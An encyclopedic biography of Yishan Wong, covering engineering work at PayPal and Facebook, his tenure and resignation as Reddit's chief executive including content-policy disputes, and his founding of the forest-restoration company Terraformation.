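# Yishan Wong: career at PayPal, Facebook, Reddit and Terraformation, and writing on technology and AI

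## Education and engineering work at PayPal and Facebook, 1997–2012

Yishan Wong is an American software engineer and executive, best known for running the discussion site Reddit from March 2012 to November 2014. Wong started at the payments company PayPal in 2001, moved to Facebook in 2005, and spent the two years before Reddit working on a shared office called Sunfire and consulting for Square, another payments company. In 2020 Wong founded Terraformation, which restores forests. Wong also writes long posts on X (Twitter until 2023), at first mostly about how social networks work and later about AI.

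### Carnegie Mellon and PayPal

Wong studied computer science at Carnegie Mellon University and, in 2000 and 2001, held a research job at its Software Engineering Institute under a boss with some forty years' more experience. *Yishan Wong's résumé* (Royle, 2023), a career interview for Fortune, reports the advice he remembered: when choosing from a range of options, he should take one of the two extremes, never the middle, because only the extremes bring extreme benefits. The advice doesn't address the extreme harms they can also bring. Wong applied it in 2020 by making Terraformation fully remote, which ruled out a common office but let the company hire anywhere in the world.

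The job market worsened sharply during that research job. In 2000, Wong had a very well paid internship and three other offers, according to *Reddit’s former CEO on surviving Silicon Valley’s dotcom crash* (Royle, 2023). Wong graduated a year later, during the crash, when Silicon Valley had lost some 200,000 jobs. PayPal made the only decent offer, and Wong "just felt lucky to get a job."

Wong stayed at PayPal until 2005. The résumé lists the whole period as senior engineering manager, though a new graduate can hardly have started at that level, and the interviews cover bosses and atmosphere more than the software. In 2002, eBay bought PayPal for $1.5 billion, and Peter Thiel, one of the founders, left the day the deal closed. According to *Max Levchin*, Grainger College of Engineering's profile of another founder, eBay brought a more traditional corporate culture, and all but 12 of the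 first 50 employees had left within four years. A reorganization after the takeover gave Wong what the résumé calls a "worst boss". The boss was "incompetent and ineffective" rather than tyrannical, and stood out because Wong's earlier bosses had been so good. Wong advises people with such a boss to get on with their work and not grow resentful.

Many of the people who left PayPal did very well. In 2007 a Fortune cover story photographed them in tracksuits and gold chains and named them the "PayPal Mafia", a joke about how closely they kept working together and investing in one another. *The 'PayPal Mafia' built a $1.5 billion fintech pioneer* (Roytburg, 2026) lists YouTube, LinkedIn, Yelp, Tesla, SpaceX and Palantir among the companies they built or funded. Lists of the group often include Wong, but as an early employee who became a manager, not as one of the founders and top executives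 who made the name famous. In the Fortune story, David Sacks, PayPal's former chief operating officer, said that prestige there depended on how few people above you could stop you doing what you wanted, and Wong's later essays on management start from nearly the same idea.

### Facebook

Wong chose Facebook because, of the companies Wong interviewed with, it felt most like early PayPal. It had around 20 employees, few enough for a candidate to ask to meet the founder, so Wong asked to meet Mark Zuckerberg to find out what kind of founder he would be. Wong recalled to Royle that Zuckerberg cared about making a good product and hardly at all about money. Wong had assumed that a leader needed more years and more skills, but Zuckerberg, who was younger and not yet old enough to drink, said that leadership was something already inside you.

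The résumé again gives a single title, engineering director, for all of 2005 to 2010. *Engineering Management*, a copy on the Chinese site 沙龙文库 of five essays Wong wrote near the end of that time, is more precise. Wong held a series of management posts from late 2006 to early 2009, starting with individual teams and ending as a director, and then went back to programming. In those years Facebook's engineering department grew from about 30 people to about 200, and its user base from under 10 million to more than 250 million.

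In a department growing that fast, much of a director's work was hiring, which meant arranging interviews quickly, collecting feedback and making an offer before a rival did. Wong also had to find engineers who could become managers, coach them through the uncertain first months, and help evaluate companies Facebook was considering buying. Wong thought the best engineers should work on internal tools, and used customer service as the example in the essays. When Facebook had 10 million users, it had just under 20 people answering them, and it was hiring in step with user growth. At that rate, 325 million users would have needed about 650 people. A small tools team automated the routine parts of the job, and 60 or 70 people were enough.

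### Crowd translation

Facebook was only in English, and translating it was another task that grew with the number of users. The interface eventually contained about 38,000 pieces of text, or roughly 230,000 words, and it kept changing. Ghassan Haddad, Facebook's director of internationalization and previously head of localization at PayPal, told Computerwoche that from 2007 the company looked for a faster alternative to translation agencies that would use people who knew the site well. In January 2008, Facebook released an application that let users translate the site.

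Wong, Grimm and colleagues (2013), in *Community Translation on a Social Network*, a patent application, describe how such a system works. A user who wants to help sees a piece of English text, with a note on where it appears, and types in a translation. Other users vote the proposals up or down. They get one vote on each and none on their own. The system then multiplies each vote, +1 or −1, by a weight that reflects how well the voter's own translations have done, and adds up the results:

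score = (weight₁ × vote₁) + (weight₂ × vote₂) + …

The translation with the higher score is the one that other users see.

Translators can see from the note that "Save" is a button for saving settings, so the right Spanish verb is *guardar* (to keep something) rather than *ahorrar* (to save money). In an example with invented numbers, both translations are proposed, and each newcomer's vote has a weight of 0.5 and each experienced translator's a weight of 2. *Ahorrar* gets five up votes from newcomers and one down vote from an experienced translator, for a score of 0.5 (2.5 − 2). *Guardar* gets three up votes from experienced translators and two down votes from newcomers, for a score of 5 (6 − 1). *Guardar* therefore wins and appears on the button, though *ahorrar* would have won a plain count by 4 to 1. The application also allows extra weight for votes from the reader's own friends.

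Whole sentences were harder to translate. *A Case Study in Community-Driven Translation of a Fast-Changing Website* (Ellis, 2009), by a Facebook engineer, gives the example of a notice that someone "wrote on your wall". In Hebrew the verb depends on the writer's sex, so translators could split the phrase and vote separately on versions for men, women and users who had not stated their sex.

Reports differ on how quickly users translated the site. Facebook (2008) announced that nearly 1,500 users had translated it into Spanish in less than four weeks. Facebook (2009) put it at two weeks, and Ellis at one. These figures may include different stages of the work, since Haddad counted one or two weeks of work by users and then another couple of weeks of checking by professionals. The 24 hours reported for French was for a draft that still had to be reviewed. Facebook also sent some of the text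 out to be translated, according to Rush (2008) in *Platform Internationalization*.

Critics at the time mostly worried about quality. The Taipei Times (2008) reported online complaints that amateurs could not translate well. An executive at Friendster, a rival network that used outside translators, told the Honolulu Advertiser that professionals would be faster and more consistent. Facebook partly conceded the point by paying professionals to check most of the users' translations, and Ellis admits that this offset much of the saving. Facebook did not pay the volunteers. Haddad told MultiLingual's *Enterprise Innovators* that "financial rewards are a no-no" and that Facebook offered ranks and a leader board.

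The method drew more than 230,000 contributors and produced versions in small languages such as Welsh, which an agency budget would probably have left out. Its effect on growth is harder to judge, because Facebook's worldwide traffic had already risen by 270 percent, to 52.2 million users, before the first translated site opened.

Wong contributed to Facebook's translation system, but it is hard to tell how much. The first patent filing dates from December 2007, a month before the release. Both the resulting patent, *Community translation on a social network* (Wong, Grimm and colleagues, 2012), and the later application list ten inventors, with Wong first, but the order of names on a US patent has no legal meaning. When Computerwoche asked Haddad whose idea the system had been, Haddad answered "we" and credited "a few Facebook engineers" with the code. Wong was one of the inventors and perhaps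 the leading one, but nothing in the record supports calling Wong the sole inventor.

### The essays on managing engineers

Wong published the five essays on a personal site after returning to programming, while still at Facebook. They advise a fast-growing company to put hiring first, let people design the processes they will have to follow, promote managers from within, assign its best engineers to tools, and employ only engineering managers who can write code. Wong states that outside hires succeed at most 80 percent of the time for engineers and 50 percent for managers, but gives no data for either figure.

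In his essay on process, Wong argues that any process slows people down a little, and that managers are badly placed to judge whether it is worthwhile. Managers get the benefits, such as reports and a sense of control, while the process slows down people a level or more below them. Engineers experience both effects. Wong therefore thinks a company should adopt a process only when the people who will use it want it and set it up themselves, and that managers who need status reports should write them.

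Wong also warns about processes that nobody imposes. An employee might write a harmless description of how the team currently launches a product. When a new employee asks how to launch one, a colleague points to the document because that is easier than explaining. In a company that doubles every year or so, most of the staff soon know only the document and treat it as a rule. Wong thinks this can be worse than an order from above, because an order comes from someone employees can argue with.

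Delaying new processes is meant to keep a company fast. By Wong's account, Facebook put off each one until just before things became chaotic, and Wong urges others to wait even longer. A small company that works twice as fast as a competitor finishes in two weeks what takes the competitor four. If it keeps that habit as it grows large, it finishes in two years what takes the competitor four, and by then the competitor may have gone out of business.

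As evidence, Wong cites companies that Facebook considered buying. Many were smaller than Facebook but had more formal process, which their own staff blamed for their slowness. Avery Pennarun, a programmer who largely agreed with the essays, pointed out in apenwarr.ca's *Notes on "The Yishan Tenets of Engineering Management"* (2011) that process and slowness may go together without one causing the other, and that slower is not always worse. The sample is also skewed. Wong says that Facebook was sometimes looking at a company because its market position was weak, so he is comparing one very successful company with some that were already losing. Firms may also add procedures because they are struggling.

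Another problem is that Wong's own essay on hiring demands a heavy process. Every engineer must interview candidates, put interviews before other work, and give feedback without even a few hours' delay. Management asks this of people who might prefer to write code, and Wong wants a culture that leaves no room for engineers who say so. He argues that good hiring benefits everyone, including people who would not choose to spend an afternoon on it. But the same can be said of many other processes, such as security reviews, which benefit users or another team while the engineers doing them see mainly the extra work. Crowd translation also depended on rules that the translators had not written, including a ban on voting for themselves and a paid review at the end.

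So the argument holds best for processes whose drawbacks and benefits both stay within one team. Wong has since moved partly away from it. The essay told managers to supply goals and context and let the organization form itself, but in 2023 Wong told Royle that very few people can work out a strategy from a goal alone, and that most also need to hear the steps.

### Sunfire, Square and other writing

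Wong left Facebook in 2010 and, with Niniane Wang, a former Google engineer, opened Sunfire Offices in Mountain View, California. It was an invitation-only workspace for friends from Facebook and Google who were between jobs and had their own projects. The landlord wanted a ten-year lease, but the founders had raised all their money up front and leased the space one year at a time, so the rent rose with each renewal. They eventually closed it because they did not want to ask their backers for more money for the same service.

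Wong has since worked out what the long lease would have been worth. It would have fixed the rent at $2 a square foot, and the market rate later reached $15. For an illustrative 5,000 square feet, Sunfire would have paid $10,000 and could have collected $75,000 from a subtenant for the same period. Wong jokes that Sunfire would have been WeWork before WeWork existed, since that company took long leases and rented the space out by the desk. But Wong also acknowledges that "maybe we dodged a bullet." If rents had fallen, the lease would have committed two people with a fixed amount of money to ten years of payments.

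Wong became an active user of the question-and-answer site Quora before leaving Facebook, and also became an adviser to the company. In 2011, Wong briefly wrote a Forbes blog called "Snippets from Silicon Valley".

Wong's best-known line from these years, "Hope is not a strategy," came from consulting at Square in 2011 and 2012. Engineers there had presented a plan that amounted to doing one thing and hoping for a particular result. Wong told their managers that a strategy begins with a list of what might happen and includes a response to each possibility that still leads to the goal. Wong says the phrase has since been repeated all over Silicon Valley, but Wong is the only source for the claim that it spread from Square. The consulting ended in 2012, the year Wong took over at Reddit.

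## Chief executive of Reddit, 2012–2014

### Reddit in early 2012

Reddit is a site where users post links and text, comment on them, and vote them up or down. Steve Huffman and Alexis Ohanian, former college roommates, founded it in 2005 with $12,000 from Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches startups. The site is made up of subreddits, topic forums that any user can create and volunteers moderate. In *Reddit ft. Steve Huffman*, a podcast episode by Sequoia Capital, which later invested in Reddit, Huffman recalls setting up early subreddits because politics was crowding programming off the front page. A single shared page also appeals to fewer people as the audience grows more varied.

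Volunteers did most of the content moderation (deciding which posts to remove and enforcing those decisions) within their own subreddits. Reddit's employees enforced a short list of site-wide rules and could close entire subreddits.

The magazine publisher Condé Nast bought Reddit in 2006 for $10 million, by Ohanian's account. The site never sold enough advertising to pay even a small staff, and every new user raised server costs. Chris Slowe, its first engineer, remembers that Reddit could not take venture capital while Condé Nast owned it. The founders left in 2009. A year later the remaining staff launched a subscription, Reddit Gold, before deciding what subscribers would get. Slowe thinks it raised more on the first day than advertising had that month. In 2011 Condé Nast made Reddit a separate company, which could hire its own chief executive and look for investors. Condé Nast's parent,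 Advance Publications, kept a majority of the shares.

Wong applied for the job that September and got it after three months of talks. Friends greeted the offer with "uproarious laughter". Wong had used Reddit for about seven years and had managed engineers at Facebook, but had never been a chief executive, and admitted this to users in an announcement quoted in The Daily Dot's *Reddit gets new CEO*. Wong asked for Ohanian to have a seat on the board, according to a later statement reprinted in NextShark's *Reddit CEO Quits Because He Hates New Office* (2014). In March 2012, users advised their new chief executive not to mess it up, and The Next Web used the advice in the headline of its report.

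### The rule on legal content

In October 2012 the news and gossip site Gawker published the real name of Violentacrez, a user who moderated many of Reddit's most notorious subreddits, including some devoted to violence and to underage girls. The man lost his job. Moderators called the article doxxing, or revealing who is behind an anonymous account, which Reddit's rules forbade. More than 70 subreddits blocked links to Gawker (Salon, 2012), and Reddit itself temporarily blocked the article sitewide.

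Wong answered with a memo to the moderators in a private subreddit, and the memo soon leaked. "We will not ban legal content even if we find it odious," he wrote. Reddit would still remove doxxing and links to pages that existed mainly to dox people, but it would allow links to journalism, even articles that named a user. Wong conceded that many pages would fall between a list of names and a news story, and that staff would have to judge those individually.

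HuffPost UK's *Reddit CEO Yishan Wong Defends Site's 'Free Speech'* quotes Wong's reasoning at length. He said Reddit's staff believed in free speech as an ideal and wanted the site to become a universal platform for discussion, though a private site may legally remove whatever it likes. The earlier policy had been unclear, he said, partly because Reddit had not been fully independent. He thought that blocking the Gawker article could not undo the naming, would draw more attention to the story and made Reddit look bad. He also thought Reddit's opponents had a right to criticize it.

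Some moderators found the memo imprecise and wanted more protection for their own identities. The Daily Dot described them as terrified that online witch hunts would reach their offline lives, and worried that Reddit would give in to outside pressure and clean up its seedier side. Reddit had already done so once, when it banned sexualized pictures of minors after condemnation in the press. The ban included pictures that were technically legal, so the rule had an exception from the start.

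A content rule based on the law spares staff from judging taste, but it does little for people outside the site who are harmed by legal posts. In 2015 Wong recalled that the argument in those days was about creepy but legal photographs of women in public places. eTeknix's *Former reddit CEO Prepares Users For the Great Purge* quotes a post in which Wong wrote that formalizing the free speech policy had "seemed like the wiser course at the time".

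### The stolen photographs

On August 31, 2014, nearly 500 private images from celebrities' phones appeared on the message board 4chan, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *#Celebgate* (2015). A Reddit user created the subreddit TheFappening to collect them. By its creator's count, it drew more than 250 million page views in a week. A Reddit systems administrator, quoted in The Register's *Reddit wipes clean leaked celeb nudie pics, tells users to zip it* (2014), said the company held an emergency meeting on the first afternoon, when many staff were away for the weekend and the traffic was breaking the site.

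Most of the pictures were on other companies' servers, and Reddit held only thumbnails. Copyright owners sent notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law under which sites remove infringing copies on request. Staff removed the thumbnails and referred the owners to the sites hosting the full pictures. Users then altered the images and reposted them. The same happened with pictures taken when a celebrity was underage, which Reddit prohibited outright.

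On September 6 Wong published a post called "Every Man Is Responsible For His Own Soul". He deplored the theft but pointed out that US law did not prohibit linking to stolen material. He wrote that Reddit considered itself "the government of a new type of community" and would try not to interfere while users chose between right and wrong. Reddit closed the subreddit at almost the same time.

People were predictably confused, and Reddit had to explain that the two events were separate. In a comment quoted by Geller in *Reddit bans r/TheFappening, the subreddit at the center of Celebgate*, Wong said that Reddit banned subreddits where people repeatedly posted material that had drawn valid copyright notices, but did not ban subreddits for being morally bad. Wong later added that spammers had been using the subreddit to spread malware.

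So the 2012 rule survived, but in an odd form. Reddit acted on copyright grounds, even though the administrator called the leak a "flagrant violation of privacy". Copyright normally belongs to whoever took the picture, so a woman could send a notice about photographs she had taken of herself but might have had no claim over those her partner had taken.

The delay annoyed people on both sides. The subreddit's creator said a ban on the Monday would have been acceptable, but that Reddit had waited until it had collected the page views. The administrator admitted that the site had set traffic records that week, but was too ashamed to share them. Responding to Wong's comparison of Reddit to a government, the journalist T.C. Sottek, quoted in the Prindle Institute's *Is Reddit Run By Angry Warlords?*, said that Reddit was the kind of government "any reasonable person would want to overthrow."

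Massanari (2017), in *#Gamergate and The Fappening*, makes the more basic criticism that Reddit's design and governance implicitly supported communities like this one. The site rewarded popular posts with points, gathered material from many subreddits in one place, and let anyone easily open a new account or subreddit. If this is right, leaving users to their own choices was not neutral, because Reddit's design was already helping the photographs spread. But being able to start again so easily also limits the effect of a ban. In 2012, Reddit had closed a subreddit for photographs of women taken without their consent, and Geller notes that the pictures soon came back under another name.

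The policy did not last long after Wong left. Business Insider's *Former Reddit CEO* reported that by 2015 Wong was writing that allowing all legal content causes trouble when discussion leads to real-life actions. Wong also wrote that staff had begun discussing harassment before the change of chief executive. Huffman, who returned that July, wrote what he calls Reddit's first content policy. He found that some employees hated certain subreddits but feared that removing them would break the site. Slowe recalls that when Reddit closed another of these subreddits around 2018, users mostly asked what had taken so long. Both men still worked for Reddit when they gave these accounts, but the site did survive the bans.

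### Growth, money and staff

Wong told Royle that, according to the histories, Reddit's users increased fivefold during the period. Ohanian's figures from November 2014 match this almost exactly, with 35 million users at the start and 174 million at the end. Page views grew roughly threefold, from about 2 billion a month in January 2012 to an average of 5.9 billion in 2014. Reddit reported monthly users, which included anyone who visited once in the month. Advertisers cared about the daily audience, which was much smaller. Huffman and a colleague calculated it in 2015 as 12 million, when the monthly figure was around 200 million.

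Wong also says that cutting technical costs kept Reddit from bankruptcy, but he gives no amounts. Revenue remained poor, and Huffman says of the company he returned to, "The revenue, everybody knew sucked." Even so, in February 2014 Reddit promised to give 10 percent of its annual advertising revenue to charities its users would choose.

In September 2014 Reddit raised $50 million from a group led by Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, who invested personally. The Register (2014) lists Peter Thiel, Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital among the other investors, and Wong also invested. The round valued Reddit at about $500 million, according to Fortune (2017). Altman told Marketplace (2014) that the site could earn money from advertising, paid features and a cut of what users bought there. Reddit had just over 60 employees and planned to hire more, mainly to build features users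 had requested.

The investors also promised to give users 10 percent of the shares they had just bought. Altman wrote in *reddit*, the blog post announcing the investment, that users create much of the value of sites like Reddit but own none of it. Some reports mistakenly described this as 10 percent of the company. At a $500 million valuation, the $50 million investment bought about 10 percent of Reddit, so the users' portion would be about 1 percent of the company, worth $5 million, or about 3 cents each if divided evenly among 174 million users.

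Nobody had worked out how to hand over the shares. In November, Primack (2014) reported in *Reddit’s new CEO may not be ‘interim’ for long* that the plan was still active and might use Bitcoin or another cryptocurrency. Reddit later called its planned version "reddit notes", but there is no record of users receiving any.

Wong was less generous with staff in these months. Employees in New York, Salt Lake City and elsewhere had to move to San Francisco by the end of 2014 or find other work. By contrast, Wong later ran Terraformation as a fully remote company. Wong also replied publicly on Reddit to a former employee's complaints about being dismissed. NextShark called the reply "epic" and, citing The New York Times, reported that it had made some current employees uncomfortable. Wong told Royle that people who dislike taking orders, as Wong does, also dislike giving them, and that Wong learned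 this too late to correct a number of mistakes at Reddit.

### The resignation

Wong resigned in early November 2014, about six weeks after Reddit announced the funding. Altman said Wong left because the board had not approved his plan for a new office. According to Altman, they disagreed about its location and how much to spend on the lease, and nobody had asked Wong to leave. Wong wanted to move the office to Daly City, just outside San Francisco, and the board wanted to stay in the city. TweakTown's *Reddit CEO steps down after a disagreement over office space* quotes Altman calling the episode one of the craziest of his professional life and saying that the board would have accepted Daly City if Wong had supplied certain data.

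Reporting from 2018 connected with a book on Reddit's history gives a less orderly account, in which the board ignored the proposal and Wong stopped coming to the office.

Within hours of the announcement, Wong confirmed Altman's reasons on Quora but gave exhaustion as a deeper one. After two and a half years in the job, Wong was "basically completely worn out". Wong wrote that a first-time chief executive had no way of knowing how much stress was normal, and that the extent of the strain became clear only when coaches and other outsiders remarked on how bad Wong had looked for months. Wong thought the office dispute could probably have been settled if the job had been less exhausting. In 2023 Wong told Royle that raising the money had used up what energy was left, and that quitting had felt like a failure.

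All three versions describe a dispute over the office, and none says the board forced Wong out. They differ on whether the board ignored the proposal or asked for data about it. Wong called the directors supportive and friendly, but Altman had just invested in Reddit and Wong held shares in it, so both had reasons to describe the parting kindly. It is also unclear when Wong resigned. Altman later joked that he had "resigned on the spot", which could be true even if Wong had already been staying away.

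The relocation order was bringing more people to the area, and Wong argued that employees would pay very high rents to live near an office in the city. An office in a cheaper suburb would have helped the newcomers, but many existing employees lived in San Francisco, and Wong admitted that the plan was very unpopular with them. Altman's complaint about cost concerned the company's lease, not employees' rents, so he and Wong could both have been right, though neither published the figures.

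Exhaustion seems the best explanation for why Wong resigned over a dispute of this size, though the evidence is mostly his own account. Ohanian lent it some support when he told Primack that the office was the last straw and that Wong also wanted more time with family.

### Ellen Pao and the "long con" comment

Ellen Pao succeeded Wong as interim chief executive, and Ohanian returned full time as executive chairman. Pao, a former venture capitalist, had been hired by Wong in 2013 to run business development and partnerships. She had become the company's second in command and was also a close friend of Wong's. Both Wong and Ohanian said they hoped she would keep the job.

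Pao led Reddit for eight months. In early July 2015 the company dismissed Victoria Taylor, who coordinated its popular question-and-answer sessions and was the moderators' main contact there. In protest, moderators shut down about half of the site's subreddits, by Slowe's estimate, and a petition for Pao's removal passed 160,000 signatures. Pao resigned on July 10, and Huffman took over.

Two days later Wong wrote that the protesters had blamed the wrong person. He said Ohanian had dismissed Taylor, as Kokalitcheva (2015) reported in *Ex-Reddit CEO claims beloved employee was fired by co-founder*. Business Insider's *Former Reddit CEO says Ellen Pao was framed* adds that Ohanian had hinted at this. Wong had left months earlier and was defending a friend, but Ohanian's hint makes the claim more credible. Alfred Lin, a partner at Sequoia, explains the trouble differently. He says Wong and Pao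 were both capable, but only a founder had the moral authority to stand up to Reddit's users. Lin had helped persuade Huffman to come back, so he was also defending his own decision.

Within hours of Pao's departure, Wong had also posted a comment in a Reddit discussion about the best "long con" ever pulled. In his story, Reddit's founders and their friends at Y Combinator regretted the sale to Condé Nast and plotted to get the company back. They recruited a young manager, and Ohanian rejected every other candidate. The manager made Condé Nast give up shares to employees and then to investors led by Altman, who joined the board. A series of staged leadership crises then let Altman bring back the founders and reduce Condé Nast to a minority owner. Wong ended with "JUST KIDDING. There's no way that could happen."

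Altman and Huffman replied in the same joking tone. Altman wrote that he could never have predicted Wong's resignation but that the rest had been "child's play", and Huffman wrote, "We all had our roles to play." Pao asked how it was funny. Gawker's *Did Reddit's Former CEO Just Reveal a "Long Con" to Sabotage the Site?* judged that Wong was mostly joking but found the story suspiciously believable.

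The story is believable because Wong built it from real events. Condé Nast did buy Reddit and later let it go, Altman did lead the 2014 investment and sit on the board, and both founders did return. But nothing outside Wong's comment shows that Ohanian rigged the hiring or that anyone staged a crisis, and several facts fit the story badly. Condé Nast had already made Reddit a separate company before it hired Wong. Huffman says that in the summer of 2015 he had hardly discussed Reddit for years, and that going back meant breaking a promise to his partner at Hipmunk, the travel site he then ran, though he might say this even if he had been part of a plot. The story's ending can be checked independently, and it had not come true by 2017, two years after Huffman's return, when Advance still owned a majority of Reddit.

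## Terraformation and the restoration of native forests

### From Reddit to forestry

Wong says he took up climate work because of the size of the problem. In *Reddit’s former CEO*, Wong (2024) calls climate change larger than anything the technology industry deals with. He had bought some dry land and was trying, naively by his own account, to restore a forest on it. After working out how much carbon that forest would take up, he wondered what would happen if people restored every forest, and calculated that this would cut atmospheric carbon by 30 percent.

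This explains why Wong chose climate work better than it explains why he left technology. According to Hutton, in *‘I’m converting Silicon Valley money into forests’*, Wong quit Reddit because of burnout, then took a couple of years off and played a lot of video games. Hutton also writes that the discovery began when Wong read an academic paper on mass reforestation in 2019 and "jumped up", whereas in the essay the calculation came first and the research confirmed it.

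Sources date Terraformation's founding to either 2019 or 2020. According to the company's *Our mission*, Wong began comparing climate measures in 2017 and founded the company in 2020. Its *Form C-AR* (2024), an annual report to the US securities regulator, gives January 1, 2020 as the date of incorporation. The 2019 date in Trellis' *Terraformation creates new role for former American Forests CEO* may reflect planting that began before incorporation, since Wong showed a reporter irrigated saplings on Christmas Eve 2019.

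### The case for three billion acres

Terraformation restores forests because growing trees store carbon that would otherwise warm the planet. Through photosynthesis, they take carbon dioxide (CO2) from the air and use the carbon to build wood and leaves. Wong sized the plan to match emissions in 2017, when people put about 41 billion tonnes of CO2 into the atmosphere. He estimated that 3 billion acres of new forest could absorb that much every year.

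That much land is hard to find. West Hawaii Today's *Yishan Wong has an ambitious idea for fighting climate change* cites an estimate by the research group Project Drawdown of 1.08 billion acres of degraded land where new forest could grow. Wong therefore turned to the 4.7 billion acres that a United Nations body lists as damaged by drought or desertification but restorable. Those acres need water, and the plan also needs native seed, trained people and money. Wong wants the planting finished by the end of the decade, according to UBS's *Yishan Wong*.

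One of the company's own projects offers a check on the carbon figure. Three billion acres is about 1.21 billion hectares, so each hectare would have to absorb:

41 billion ÷ 1.21 billion ≈ 34 tonnes of CO2 a year

In Ghana the company is helping to restore up to 2,300 hectares of mangroves, trees that grow in salty coastal water. Terraformation (2025) expects them to absorb a million tonnes by 2064, over 40 years:

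1,000,000 ÷ 2,300 ÷ 40 ≈ 11 tonnes per hectare a year

At that rate, 3 billion acres would absorb about 13 billion tonnes a year, or a third of 2017 emissions. Terraformation's *California Assembly Bill 1305 Seller Disclosures* (2024), a legally required statement, gives a lower estimate for the same project: 17,842 tonnes a year, or about 8 per hectare. The comparison is rough, because 2,300 hectares is a maximum and growth in some years is faster than the 40-year average. But Wong's plan requires at least three times the Ghanaian rate, and much of that absorption would have to come from former desert.

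### Water for the pilot site

The pilot site is 45 acres that Wong owns near the northern tip of Hawaii Island, where logging and then cattle destroyed a sandalwood forest. Wong thought a method that worked in such a dry, windy and expensive place would work anywhere.

Half an acre of solar panels, with batteries, powers a desalination plant that turns brackish (slightly salty) water into fresh. Pumps force the water through membranes that hold back the salt, a process called reverse osmosis. About half comes out fresh and runs through drip lines to the seedlings. The other half comes out twice as salty as it went in, but about half as salty as seawater. The plant can make 34,000 gallons of fresh water a day, or roughly 750 for each acre.

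Jill Wagner, the forestry consultant who worked on the site and later became the company's head of forestry, had seen brackish water kill plants elsewhere and doubted the project could work without desalination. She judges success by whether the plants survive without irrigation, then flower and set seed, and finally whether those seeds grow into another generation. Wong allowed 20 years for a forest to stop needing irrigation, but Wagner expected this one to take less time.

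Wong estimated that doing the same for 3 billion acres would cost $3 trillion for planting and another $3 trillion a year for 20 years of irrigation, in a worst case where all the land is desert. That comes to $63 trillion, or $21,000 an acre. West Hawaii Today cites an estimate that 2°C of warming would cost the world economy $69 trillion by 2100, so on these figures, even forests that prevented all of that damage would save only $6 trillion more than they cost.

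The company's main projects have since moved to wetter places: Ghana's coastal wetlands, Colombia and Cameroon. In 2026 its long-term aim was a trillion trees across tropical forests. In the 2024 essay Wong argues that anyone solving a very large problem should avoid new technology because it brings bugs and takes years to deploy, whereas a sapling starts removing carbon on its first day. That advice fits the current projects better than the first project, which depended on what the UBS profile calls the world's largest fully off-grid solar desalination plant.

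### Seed banks

Foresters often grow whichever species they can buy rather than those a local forest needs, according to UBS's *Seed banking*. A seed bank lets them gather native seed when it ripens and sow it when the site is ready. Collectors pick ripe seed, ideally from many parent plants so that the new forest is genetically varied. Workers remove the pulp and husks, then dry the seed in low-humidity air, because damp seed rots or sprouts, and freezing can damage it. They store the dried seed cold in airtight containers. Before planting, a nursery can germinate a sample to see how much of the batch is still alive. Drying kills the seed of some tropical trees and many mangroves, so nurseries must plant those fresh.

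Terraformation fitted the equipment into a 40-foot shipping container with solar panels, three workstations and room for 3 to 5 million seeds. In 2021 it offered the container at cost for $100,000. Wagner told Hutton that a trillion trees would need two trillion seeds. Even at 5 million seeds per container, storing them would take 400,000 containers costing $40 billion, a tiny fraction of the cost of irrigation. By late 2026, Terraformation reported 19 seed banks holding 145 million seeds, enough for about 70 million trees at Wagner's ratio of two seeds per tree.

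### The accelerator and carbon credits

A carbon credit certifies that a project has removed a tonne of CO2 from the air or kept a tonne from entering it. Companies buy credits to offset their own emissions. A new forest earns credits only as its trees grow, but the forester has to pay for seed, nurseries and wages at the start. In 2022, Terraformation interviewed 230 forestry organizations in 63 countries, and 95 percent named funding as their top obstacle.

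That year it launched an accelerator for young forestry projects, modeled on startup programs such as Y Combinator, Reddit's first backer. According to the World Economic Forum's *Terraformation*, a team begins with a feasibility study and training in carbon markets and reforestation. It then writes a design document so that it can register the project for carbon credits. The company's main projects follow the rules of Verra, which sets standards for these credits. An outside auditor first validates the plan, and Verra later issues credits for growth that auditors have confirmed. Companies that help pay for a group of teams secure access to the teams' future credits.

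By early 2025 the accelerator had received more than 800 applications, but only about 19 teams had completed the first phase, and nine had gone on to design and registration.

Wong wrote in 2024 that projects had gone from conception to registration in 12 to 18 months, among the fastest anywhere. He may have meant their first listing with Verra, because full certification takes longer. The Colombian project, for example, began in September 2023 and was still in the final stages of certification in April 2026, according to Grupo Argos' *Sembrando Futuro 2.0, a native species restoration project in Colombia* (2026).

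### Funding and results

Wong started Terraformation with money he had made at Facebook and a few million dollars from investors. In 2021 the company raised $30 million, according to Trellis' *Ex-Reddit CEO raises $30M to offer ‘reforestation in a box’*. The lead investor was Apollo Projects, the firm of Sam and Max Altman. Sam Altman had also led the 2014 investment in Reddit, and Max Altman was on Terraformation's board by 2024. In a crowdfunding campaign that closed in February 2022, 3,291 people invested or reserved a place, according to Republic, which hosted the campaign.

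Terraformation had to publish accounts because it raised money from the public. Its revenue rose from $1.1 million in 2022 to $1.9 million in 2023, and its annual loss fell from $15.7 million to $12.5 million. It ended 2023 with $23.4 million in cash, enough to cover a little under two years of losses at that rate. It had 60 employees in April 2024. Nobody had audited the 2023 figures, but Wong signed them under a law that makes deliberate misstatement a crime.

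The planting figures are the company's own. Terraformation (2026) lists 5.4 million native trees among its results for 2025, "up from 2.3 million in 2024". The 5.4 million must be a running total, with about 3 million trees added in 2025, because a year earlier the company had given nearly 2.4 million as its total since it began. Hawaii accounted for fewer than 40,000 trees by early 2025.

The company also reports 2,155 hectares restored, about 5,300 acres, or one acre for every 560,000 in Wong's goal. Wong never expected to plant it all and told Hutton that the aim was to inspire "1,000 copy cats". A thousand companies that each restored the same area would have covered one acre in 560 of the goal. According to a UN report described in Eco-Business' *Nature is making a comeback, but the world must move faster*, 252 million hectares are under restoration worldwide. That is about a fifth of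 the area Wong has in mind, though some of the land being restored may not be forest.

Terraformation's public totals count trees planted rather than trees still alive. Karen Holl, who studies tree planting at the University of California, Santa Cruz, says in Bloomberg's *Reddit’s Former CEO Wants You to Buy a Subscription for Trees* that surprisingly many groups cannot say how many of their trees survive. Wong replied that corporate partners are given the rates at which trees survive to maturity. Individuals, who have been able to subscribe for $25 a month since 2025, get photographs and progress updates because Wong thinks the public wants a very simple account. The company's oldest trees were then about six years old, so any rate of survival to maturity was still largely a forecast.

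The best outside evidence is about the projects' design. Sylvera, which rates carbon projects and does not sell credits, gave the Colombian project an A, as announced in Terraformation's *Sembrando Futuro 2.0 earns ‘A’ rating from Sylvera* (2026). The Cameroonian project also has an A. Both are "pre-issuance" ratings, which Sylvera gives before a project has any credits to sell, so they cannot confirm how much carbon the trees will store.

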